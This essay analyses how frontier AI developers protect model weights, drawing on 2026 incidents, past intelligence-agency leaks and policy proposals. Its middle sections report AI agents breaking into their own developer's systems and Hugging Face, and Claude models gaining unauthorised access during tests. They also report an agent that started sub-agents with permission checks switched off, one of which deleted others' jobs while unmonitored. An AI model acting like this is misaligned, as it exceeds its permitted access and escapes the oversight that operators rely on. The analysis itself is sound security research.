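The people involved worked for data-labelling vendors, companies whose staff write and rate answers to help train models. They exploited a flaw in a platform for collecting this data and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They did not access any model weights or customer data.

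Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The two weeks are a better guide than the 90 minutes to how well it could detect misuse.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the contractors were unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, but considered distillation the greater danger. Two weeks of unrestricted conversations could have provided useful training examples, and cancelling the key would not recover any that had already left the company.

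The contractors belonged to a much larger group with some access. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people at such vendors exchanged roughly 133 million messages with Anthropic's models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Only the vendors had vetted these people. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nobody noticed the gap for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

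Anthropic was choosing the members of Project Glasswing individually at the time, but this did not stop people from reaching the same model through a training platform. A company that withholds a model therefore also has to count its suppliers, testers and their staff among the people who might gain access.

### The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI

Three researchers in India broke into OpenAI in 2026 with help from Claude, a model made by its main rival, Anthropic (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, work for Hacktron, a small security firm. They reported the flaws to OpenAI, and the story became public in September.

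The researchers combined two flaws to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent less than $3,000 on AI use, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026). To demonstrate their access, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

This access could have been valuable to a thief, because a repository may contain training methods and an employee's chats may describe unfinished work. An attacker who can propose changes might also try to insert malicious code into a program that later runs near the weights, although someone would normally have to approve the change. No public account of the break-in describes access to weights, and The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) mentions only the repository.

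The most worrying detail is the low cost. Hacktron's spending on AI was less than a third of the budget that RAND assumes for a lone professional hacker (OC2), though Hacktron's figure excludes the three researchers' time. The break-in shows that a small, skilled team could get inside a leading developer cheaply, but not that OpenAI's protection for weights is below SL3. RAND's levels apply to the systems that hold weights, and a company may guard its other systems less strictly.

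OpenAI paid the researchers a bounty of $6,500. Operation Zero's first contract with Williams was worth about $240,000. The two prices are not directly comparable, because the broker was buying a working exploit that it could resell, but someone with a way into OpenAI could probably sell it for far more than the bounty. The public knows about this break-in because the researchers chose to report it. Nobody can tell from their report whether anyone else had used the same flaws first.

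### Break-ins by the companies' own models

AI agents can also get into systems that their developers meant to keep closed. OpenAI's agents worked together to exploit a flaw in the infrastructure behind the company's cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). An internal research model found the flaw in Artifactory, an outside company's program for storing software files. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

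Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' hacking safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents only in a large review of past tests. According to thezvi, it began the review because of the events at OpenAI.

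None of these accounts mentions weights leaving a company. An incident on one of Anthropic's computing clusters is more relevant to that danger. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with "very sensitive resources". Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs belonging to other people. The automatic monitoring did not cover this employee's AI use, so Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone.

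Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but according to ai.rud.is, the company has no record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. According to the August report, Anthropic's monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on its most sensitive clusters.

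The CIA had the same problem with DevLAN. An agent makes the problem more serious because it works with an employee's access, can start copies of itself and may do a lot before anyone checks. Such an agent fits best as an insider in RAND's scheme.

### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese firms had run large distillation campaigns against American models. Anthropic made similar accusations that month in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accused of copying its models. The campaigns targeted the models Anthropic sells to the public, not Mythos.

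An egress limit does not stop distillation, because the stolen answers leave the network as ordinary customer traffic. They also amount to very little data. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes another model noticeably better at certain dangerous tasks. If each transcript were 30 kilobytes, the amount Brown and colleagues assume an average user receives in a day, 10,000 of them would total 300 megabytes. Transcripts ten times as long would total 3 gigabytes, still under a daily limit of 10 gigabytes.

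Anthropic tries to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Since Fable 5, a smaller model has also paraphrased much of what the main model writes between steps of a long task, for example before it runs a program. To test these measures, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts, both with and without the protections. The protected transcripts were clearly less useful for teaching coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

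As of 15 July, the paraphrasing applied only to Fable 5. A fault had weakened it on one service for a few days after the launch. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

By distilling the public product, a rival could probably copy part of a withheld model's hacking ability, though later and less reliably than by stealing the model. Because of Fable's classifiers, a rival that asked for exploits would mostly collect a weaker model's answers. But Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, and a rival can collect plenty of examples of both.

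The evidence for these campaigns comes mainly from American companies and agencies, which have commercial and political reasons to accuse Chinese rivals. Anthropic can readily see suspicious accounts and large volumes of similar questions, but it can see much less of what a laboratory in China later does with the answers. A resemblance between two models does not prove that one was trained on the other's answers, because developers train on text from the internet, which now includes a great deal written by Claude and ChatGPT. The evidence that the campaigns took place is stronger than the evidence of how much they improved the Chinese models.

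Preventing distillation could also make stealing a model's weights more attractive, since someone who can no longer get what they want through the interface has more reason to try theft. Anthropic expects this incentive to grow as it checks customers more carefully, keeps more data and makes its models' answers harder to learn from.

### The NSA as a user of Mythos

According to news reports, the NSA, which once lost its own hacking tools, now uses Mythos, one of the models that companies most want to protect. In June 2026, Mythos found flaws in classified systems during a test. The test does not show that the model attacked the government on its own initiative or that anyone stole classified information.

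The result is still notable because classified systems usually have to pass a formal security review before use. The CIA had approved DevLAN through such a review too. A model that finds flaws in approved systems lets their owners fix them, but it would also reveal those flaws to an adversary who had stolen a copy and could reach the systems.

The risk to the weights depends on how an agency uses the model. If its staff send questions to machines that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, the agency has no copy of the weights to lose. But the questions could reveal which software it wants to attack, so they may be secret. If the agency needs the model on a network with no outside connection, the weights must be stored there, and the developer must trust the agency to protect them. The agency might do this better than a young company, but there would be one more site to defend and another group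 of insiders with access.

Exploits that an agency finds with a model also become state hacking tools in the ordinary sense. They are small enough for one person to take away on a drive, even if the model's weights never leave the developer's data centre.

### An outside rating at or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter for the rating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives the rating as "at or below" Level 3, a looser description that could also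 mean SL1.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what they would need to defend against a state such as China.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation because outsiders can read a company's policies and talk to former staff, but they cannot check where every copy of the weights is, how low the egress limits are or whether anyone responds to an alert. An internal inspection might raise the rating, or lower it by finding problems that outsiders are unlikely to know about, such as a forgotten backup or the shared passwords that the CIA's investigators found when they inspected DevLAN.

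A single rating also doesn't show where a company's defences are weak. A company could have several SL4 measures and still rate below SL3 because it lacked one that SL3 requires. "Just below SL3" could describe a company with strong defences and one important gap, or one that falls slightly short on everything, and the two would need different remedies.

Mehta reports that Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can access. All of these measures could slow the companies' work on new models. Rosen also wants the government to share its classified threat assessments and security expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI. She said they could do a lot more and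 that the government should require them to.

### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic's August risk report supports the most important part of the rating. The company wrote that its safeguards were meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It called sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of new zero-days "out of scope". It added that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could currently stop them, and Faisal reports that it was investing heavily in becoming able to do so.

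When Anthropic introduced these protections in May 2025, it distinguished basic insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have standing access or can request temporary access. An employee in a position like Schulte's or Williams's would count as a sophisticated insider, because both had access through their jobs to the material they stole. Some staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models could also qualify, although Anthropic neither hires nor supervises them.

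If Anthropic does not claim to stop the insiders with the best access, then by its own description it is somewhat below SL3, as Rosen also believes. Anthropic's objection about internal access therefore does little to discredit the rating. This argument applies only to Anthropic. There is less public evidence about OpenAI's weights, because the break-ins there involved other systems.

"Out of scope" does not mean that Anthropic has no defence against such people. ai.rud.is lists ten controls that the company says it uses to protect weights:

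| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Cap how fast data can leave |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | Stops one person from acting alone |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run |
| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password useless without a physical device |
| Device authorisation | Blocks logins from unregistered computers |
| Limits on cloud storage locations | Restrict where staff can put files |
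| Hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts | Makes administrators prove their identity again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Makes it harder to move from one part of the network to another |
| Central monitoring | Collects records in one place and looks for unusual activity |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive commands from unapproved locations |

Several of these measures go beyond ordinary good practice. RAND places two-party approval in SL3, and egress limits in SL4 if the company enforces them in hardware. Together they would make a theft like Schulte's considerably harder.

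It is difficult to say how much harder, because Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, redacted the caveats in the public version, and did not say which six. Two-party approval, for example, might cover every copy of the weights or only those in certain data centres. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the list of exceptions, since it would help an attacker, but without it outsiders cannot judge whether the exceptions are minor.

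Anthropic also expects securing its models to become harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from different suppliers, some with less mature security than others, and each new site gives attackers another target. Models are also improving faster than defences, so groups that once lacked the skill for a sophisticated attack may soon be able to attempt one.

The August report covers events up to 15 July, so some details may be out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI said in December that they had since tightened security around their most capable models, though they did not say that they could now stop an attack by a state.

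Anthropic has to protect a model called Model 2, which it uses heavily for coding, agent work and producing data and has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to sell, so danger may not be the reason for withholding it. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi thought its theft would be extremely bad and objected that Anthropic was still taking only the precautions it had designed for attackers without state backing. Because Model 2 has no outside customers, Anthropic could at least give it a much stricter egress limit than Fable's.

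### How far to trust a company's own reports

Admissions like these are more credible than reassurances because a company gains little by exaggerating its weaknesses. Anthropic did not have to reveal that an agent had run unmonitored on a sensitive cluster, and outsiders would probably never have found out. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and it chooses what to publish. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have asked for an external review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it did not.

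Members of Congress have had trouble getting more information. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about the three test incidents, including whether the company could now say there had been no others and which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. An answer to the second question would do more to help outsiders judge the risk to the weights than another general description of the controls would.

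Disclosure also makes comparisons misleading, because a company that publishes its mistakes looks worse than one that makes the same mistakes but discloses less. Anthropic and OpenAI feature in nearly all the incidents here, but this does not show that their competitors are more secure.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic has revised its commitments more than once. In May 2025 it introduced its ASL-3 standard, the protections behind the August report, as a precaution for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". In February 2026 it replaced its overall policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that ASL-3 proved feasible and that earlier versions of the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks.

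Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains recommendations for the whole industry. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that these call for security against insiders, including the chief executive, and mention RAND's SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps a separate chapter for industry-wide recommendations. Under these, theft of weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have a high level of access.

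Anthropic is candid that it has not reached the level of security it recommends. But the recommendation is addressed to everyone and does not bind any particular developer, so Anthropic can keep training stronger models while its own security stays below that level.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. SL2 is not designed to stop a criminal syndicate or an insider, so a company following the framework could guard a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills less strictly than Anthropic already does. The SL2 recommendation predates any such model and now looks too low.

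As of April 2025, OpenAI's framework did not use RAND's levels. If a model reached "Critical", the top grade, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that grade. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking and released the model to approved customers, so it presumably either considers the condition met or has changed it. If the reviews are right that OpenAI is at or just below SL3, its controls for a "Critical" model would not be enough to keep out a capable state.

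## Security practices the leaks show to be inadequate

Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, compared the model with the NSA's lost tools. Intelligence agencies had built earlier hacking capabilities of this kind in classified programs with at least nominal accountability, and some had still escaped and done enormous damage. Anthropic, a commercial company, had already exposed information about Mythos by accident. Krishnan did not expect restricted access to contain the model for long.

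*Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports a related worry from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Chaudhry sees a "governance gap" because AI is entering offensive hacking operations faster than policymakers can decide how it should be used or secured. Nolan illustrates Chaudhry's point with the Shadow Brokers leak.

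Applied to the theft of weights, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies had strong reasons to keep their hacking tools secret and decades of practice, and they still lost some.
2. A withheld model would be at least as useful to a criminal or a rival state as those tools were.
3. AI developers protect their weights no better than the agencies protected their tools.
4. Developers are therefore likely to lose a withheld model sooner or later.

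Neither Krishnan nor Chaudhry makes exactly this argument. Krishnan is concerned with containment in general and expects others to have comparable models within 18 months, whether or not anyone steals one. He also offers little evidence for the third premise, which is the least certain. Security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, while the CIA's DevLAN belonged below SL1, so the developers may already have better security than the CIA did.

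The third premise depends on which practices failed and whether AI developers still rely on them. Some practices failed to prevent theft even though the employer followed them. In other cases, the employer never applied an obvious control, so the theft is weak evidence about how well that control works.

| Practice | Main case against it | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in vetted staff | Martin, Pho, Schulte, Williams | By design |
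| Deterrence by prosecution | Williams | By design |
| Isolated network without control of portable drives | CIA, Trenchant | The CIA had no effective control; Trenchant's rules are not public |
| Shared administrator accounts | CIA | Never applied individual accounts |
| Broad access to the whole archive | CIA | Never compartmented most tools |
| Logs that nobody reviews | CIA | Never applied monitoring |
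| Inquiry run by someone with access | Trenchant | By design |
| Reliance on a partner's security | Trenchant | By design |
| No plan for the day after a theft | CIA | Never prepared one |

### Vetting and the threat of prison

A background check can only cover what happened before it was done. Williams would have looked like a safe choice to almost any employer. In 2008 and 2009, according to Zero Day, he worked on a team at Australia's electronic intelligence agency that helped test and certify equipment for the country's classified networks. He told the court that his depression and anxiety began in early 2020, two years before his first sale.

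Thiergart and colleagues propose repeating the checks every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive. Williams would have gone through three checks during his 40 months of thefts. Their draft also proposes that the company's security, legal and personnel staff work together to look for warning signs, such as conflicts with colleagues. This might have worked better on Schulte, whose managers knew about his quarrels, than on Williams, whose salary explained much of his spending.

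The threat of prison did not stop Williams either. A judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in February 2024, and 16 months later Williams signed another contract even though he knew the FBI was investigating. The threat may have deterred other people from stealing, but nobody can count them. Prosecution is a weak deterrent for someone who expects to get away with it, and weaker still for an intelligence officer in another country.

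Someone who stole weights might also face lighter charges than someone who leaked government secrets. Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, and his lawyer told the court that the charges would have been more serious if prosecutors had believhe knew the exploits would go to the Russian government. Like the exploits, weights belong to a company, so stealing them would probably lead to similar charges unless the government had classified them.

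Two-person approval reduces the need to trust any individual. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it with cryptography, by splitting the key that unlocks the weights among different people so that each part is useless without the others. At least one approver must come from the most thoroughly vetted group, and companies should consider rotating the pairs so that two people have less opportunity to plan a theft together. The Williams case suggests that the second approver also should not report to the first, because a subordinate may find it hard to refuse the general manager.

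Requiring a second person's approval only for copying the weights or unlocking them on a new machine is more practical than requiring it for every experiment. These tasks are fairly rare, so a delay of an hour or so should be tolerable. Requiring approval for every experiment would greatly slow research, and people would soon approve requests without reading them.

The NSA found even a control as limited as two-person access hard to introduce. In 2012 and 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents, and the agency responded with 40 security measures, including two-person access to its data centres. In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General visited four sites and found unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment at three of them. A news story reposted on the Interesting People mailing list reports that in 2018 the NSA's own inspector general was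 still finding plans for multi-person access that the agency had not carried out. The agency had not fully adopted the two-person rule at those sites, so the lapses were not failures of the rule itself.

### Isolated networks and portable drives

There is no public evidence that an outsider broke into the CIA's isolated network or Trenchant's. Isolation apparently kept outsiders from breaking in, but it could not stop insiders from carrying data out. According to Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools Due to Its Own Lousy Security*, prosecutors at Schulte's trial presented evidence that he had put his own CDs and thumb drives into his CIA workstation.

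Banning portable drives completely is difficult because an isolated network still needs software updates and data from outside. The NSA allowed only approved people, called data transfer agents, to use the drives. Before Snowden's disclosures, it did not know how many agents it had because its list had become corrupted. One of the 40 measures was meant to reduce the number of agents. In 2014 the agency made everyone reapply, which gave it a count, but the Inspector General found that the number then rose steadily for a year. NSA officials replied that the agency's needs changed daily and that it had to balance security against its mission. An AI company racing its competitors would face much the same pressure to grant exceptions.

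Hardware that never releases the weights in readable form would make those exceptions less dangerous. If the weights are encrypted everywhere except inside the AI chip, a stolen drive contains only scrambled data, and the key stays in the hardware.

Current chips do not fully protect model weights, and better encryption would not close every gap. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a thief might combine several individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Current products cannot prevent this. A company could limit its chips to a small set of programs that it has checked in combination, but writing and checking those programs would take a lot of work.

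This replacement would probably slow research the most. Today, a researcher can open a session on a machine that holds the weights, try an idea and correct a mistake within minutes. Under the draft SL5 standard, all code would need testing and a digital signature before it ran near the weights, so the same correction could take hours or days. Thiergart and colleagues propose reducing the delay by allowing untested code elsewhere on the isolated network. For example, the strongest model could plan experiments inside the protected area, and weaker models could carry them out in the rest of the network.

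The draft standard mentions one workaround for training a single model across several sites. The sites would exchange updates once a day on physical drives, but the standard calls this speculative.

### Shared accounts and open archives

The CIA had no good reason to let DevLAN's users share administrator passwords. Individual accounts are a basic security measure, and even SL1 limits shared accounts. Sharing passwords may also have made Schulte harder to prosecute. His lawyers argued that security was so poor that hundreds of employees or contractors might have had access to the same information, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*.

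Before Snowden's disclosures, the NSA did not know how many people had administrator-level powers, and it later told auditors that it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to track them. It withdrew these powers from some users and made them reapply, but the number of people with such powers kept rising afterward.

For weights, the equivalent measure is to keep few copies and record where each one is and who can open it. Copies are hard to count because they take several forms. Developers save snapshots during training in case something goes wrong, and the later ones may be almost as capable as the finished model. Engineers also make compressed versions that run faster, and cloud companies hold copies to serve customers.

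Backups protect a model from loss but add copies that can be stolen. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), Chaudhry recommends keeping encrypted backups of weights offline and away from the main site, so that a fire or sabotage cannot destroy the model. But Schulte took the CIA's archive from its backups. A company can retrain a lost model at great expense, but it cannot make a stolen one secret again, which is a reason to keep very few backups and store their keys somewhere else.

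Limiting access in this way would be a small inconvenience for most researchers, because they can work with a model through an interface. The exceptions include people who study the model's internals, who would have to do that work inside the protected area. Others would sometimes find that the company had deleted an old snapshot they wanted, or would have to wait for time on the few machines allowed to hold the weights.

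### Logs and inquiries

The CIA had no robust record of activity on DevLAN, while Trenchant had logs but gave Williams access to all of them. A better monitoring program would have helped the CIA, but it might have done nothing for Trenchant unless someone other than Williams had been reading the results.

The NSA had identified this weakness but not fixed it. Government Executive (2017) reports that the agency failed to fully implement some security measures after Snowden's disclosures, including technology to oversee privileged users.

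Independent monitoring means sending each log entry immediately to a system that the administrators cannot alter, where people who do not report to them read it. Chaudhry recommends tamper-proof logs, immediate alerts for unusual behaviour such as large transfers at odd hours, and spot-checks by outsiders. An inquiry into a theft should begin with a list of everyone who had access, and nobody on that list should supervise the inquiry. In a young AI company, the list may include most of the senior staff, in which case the investigators would have to come from outside.

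Taking Williams off the inquiry would have been almost no burden on Trenchant. Monitoring is a greater burden, though it mainly reduces privacy and takes up reviewers' time rather than slowing experiments. Participants at a 2025 meeting of about 50 experts, organised by the Federation of American Scientists, noted that security analysts already sort through a huge number of alerts. They also thought it unacceptable, from a national security perspective, for developers to rely on outsiders to tell them about a break-in. The CIA and Trenchant both learned of their losses from outsiders.

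A company can test whether anyone reads its logs by staging a theft. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion and an insider's login. This would be a much better test than a questionnaire. It would also teach government hackers how to reach the weights, and a written report of what worked would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

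### Partners' security

The governments that bought Trenchant's exploits could lose them through the supplier even if they followed every rule for protecting secrets in their own buildings. Public records do not show whether any of these governments had inspected Trenchant's network. AI developers depend on partners in more ways, including cloud companies that hold weights and vendors whose staff test models. Contractors at such vendors have already used Mythos Preview without permission.

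Thiergart and colleagues want developers to put security requirements in supplier contracts and make suppliers pass those requirements on to subcontractors, with checks that reach suppliers four or five steps away. A contract gives the developer grounds to inspect a supplier before a theft or sue it afterwards, but it does not detect the theft. Keeping weights off a partner's machines is safer unless the hardware prevents the partner from reading them. Partners that only need to use a model can do so through an interface, as Project Glasswing's members did.

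A developer that refused to use less secure data centres would have less computing capacity, so it would train its models more slowly and serve fewer customers. Anthropic expects to keep adding suppliers, some with less mature security, so reliance on partners is probably the practice that developers will find hardest to give up.

### The day after a theft

The CIA had not prepared anything to limit the damage if its tools leaked. The NSA seems to have done better, if it did warn Microsoft in time for the March 2017 patch. The NSA had a definite list of flaws to report, but a developer whose model was stolen could not draw up a complete list, because the thief could use the model to find flaws that nobody else knew about.

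The developer could still give likely victims an early warning. It could immediately tell software makers about every unreported flaw its own copy had found, and use the same model to give hospitals, banks and utilities emergency help. It could also ask cloud companies to look for signs that someone was running a stolen copy. These measures would work much better if the developer had arranged the contacts, legal permissions and order of priority in advance.

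Preparing such a plan would hardly slow research. Carrying it out could seriously harm the company, because it would have to admit the theft quickly, perhaps before it was sure what the thief had taken. A legal deadline would make it harder for the company to delay. Krishnan mentions rules CISA has been developing that would require critical infrastructure operators to disclose a breach within 72 hours. A similar rule could apply to stolen weights.

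The next attack could be worse than those of 2017. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, and NotPetya's creators tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Anyone planning for stolen model weights should not assume that attackers will make the same mistake or show the same restraint.

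### Where the comparison is weakest

The known leaks are a selected sample, because secrets that were kept produced no court cases, so they cannot support the word "likely" in the argument's conclusion. They do support the weaker conclusion that a developer should plan for theft even if it trusts its staff.

Theft of weights could also have worse consequences than the theft of an exploit. Installing a patch protects a machine from an exploit, but a stolen model can keep finding new flaws, and its weights cannot be recalled. GovAI treats the Shadow Brokers leak as an unusual natural experiment, in which exploits that only an elite agency could develop suddenly became available to everyone. Two very destructive worms followed within months, suggesting that other attackers had been held back by a lack of such exploits, which a stolen model could supply repeatedly.

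Patches would still help against a stolen model if defenders had a comparable one. How much they helped would depend on how quickly people installed them, and slow installation was also the main problem in 2017.

Other differences make stealing weights harder or less serious. Weights take much longer to move over a network than an exploit does, and a thief needs expensive hardware to run them. Weights also lose value as better models appear. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that models with public weights trail the leading ones by six to nine months. If that gap is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027, and a thief would gain very little by stealing Mythos Preview after that.

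This ageing also limits how much a developer must spend on security, because only its newest models need the strictest protection. The developer can relax that protection once anyone can download a similar model. By contrast, an agency may have to guard a good zero-day for many years.

On balance, the leaks are a better guide to how a model might be stolen than to what would happen next. An employee with a grudge or a supplier with poor security poses much the same problem for an AI company as for the CIA. The damage from a theft would depend on how far ahead the model was, who had taken it and how well defenders had prepared, and the Shadow Brokers leak is only a limited guide to those factors.

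### Should governments require better security?

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not spend enough on security on their own. A developer pays the whole cost of protecting its model but suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with it. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model to use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that do not.

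The Federation of American Scientists suggests phasing in security standards for weights, partly through the government's own purchasing rules. It also suggests liability and insurance schemes that reward good security. Krishnan wants the government to have powers like those of the US aviation regulator, which can ground a whole fleet at once if an aircraft model proves unsafe. He applies this mainly to fixing flaws in critical infrastructure, but the same reasoning could apply to AI data centres.

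The agencies' records suggest that complying with mandatory standards does not ensure security. DevLAN met all of the CIA's requirements. In 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of its 40 measures, but the Department of Defense Inspector General later found that it had only partly completed some of those 34. A legal requirement could likewise lead AI companies to report compliance without being secure, unless inspectors had access to the companies' systems and permission to attack them.

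Nevo would go further and have the government own some of the most secure data centres, with companies helping to run them, as they do at US national laboratories. He expects the data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would first build small pilot sites to run finished models. These sites could also house a model found after training to need much better protection. Government custody would make it easier to investigate staff and share secret intelligence about threats. But the NSA and the CIA lost their own hacking tools, and a government that held the weights might be tempted to use the models for its own hacking.

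Nevo wants the government to develop the means of reaching SL5 without making companies use them yet, to avoid slowing research now. But the full protection would take time to activate. The SL5 Task Force hopes that a prepared developer could do it within six months of deciding to, which is almost as long as Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-6 Cyber. If officials waited for proof that a model was dangerous, they might finish securing it just as rivals caught up, so some protection has to be in place before training ends.

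Others would put more effort into helping defenders. If the NSA had reported the EternalBlue flaw as soon as it found it, most machines might have had the patch long before the leak, though the agency would have lost a valuable source of intelligence. Some security experts and open-source developers told Nolan that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos. In April, Krishnan proposed the smaller step of reserving part of Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits for infrastructure operators with little money. He also pointed out that most water utilities and hospitals lack the security staff to act quickly on what the model finds.

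Wider access to a model need not make its weights much easier to steal. Hospitals can use the model through an interface without receiving the weights. More users would create more opportunities for misuse, though, and their outgoing traffic would require a looser limit on how much data can leave the servers. Publishing the weights would make theft unnecessary and help attackers and defenders at the same time.

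The Stimson Center worries that tight control of advanced models concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies. It notes that a government can use safety rules to punish companies it dislikes, and that countries that see Washington cut off access may turn to Chinese models. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, made a similar point about companies, remarking to Nolan on "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors".

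The Stimson Center also argues that restrictions delay attackers only briefly, while drawing money and attention away from fixing vulnerable systems. The administration proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million in the same year that the US government tightened its control of AI models. NHS hospitals could have kept WannaCry out by managing their firewalls properly, which supports the case for resilience. Such defences help whether an attacker has stolen a model, distilled one or downloaded it legally. But the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

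Most of this criticism concerns who may use a model, not who may copy its weights. A company can guard the weights closely and still sell access to the model to millions of people, so better protection against theft need not concentrate power much further. Security and public access do conflict at SL5, because a fully isolated network cannot serve the public. The claim that restrictions draw effort away from resilience is also less convincing for weight security. An AI company would pay for its own guards and encrypted chips with money that would not otherwise have gone to defenders such as a hospital's IT department. Government-owned data centres, however, would compete with CISA for public money.
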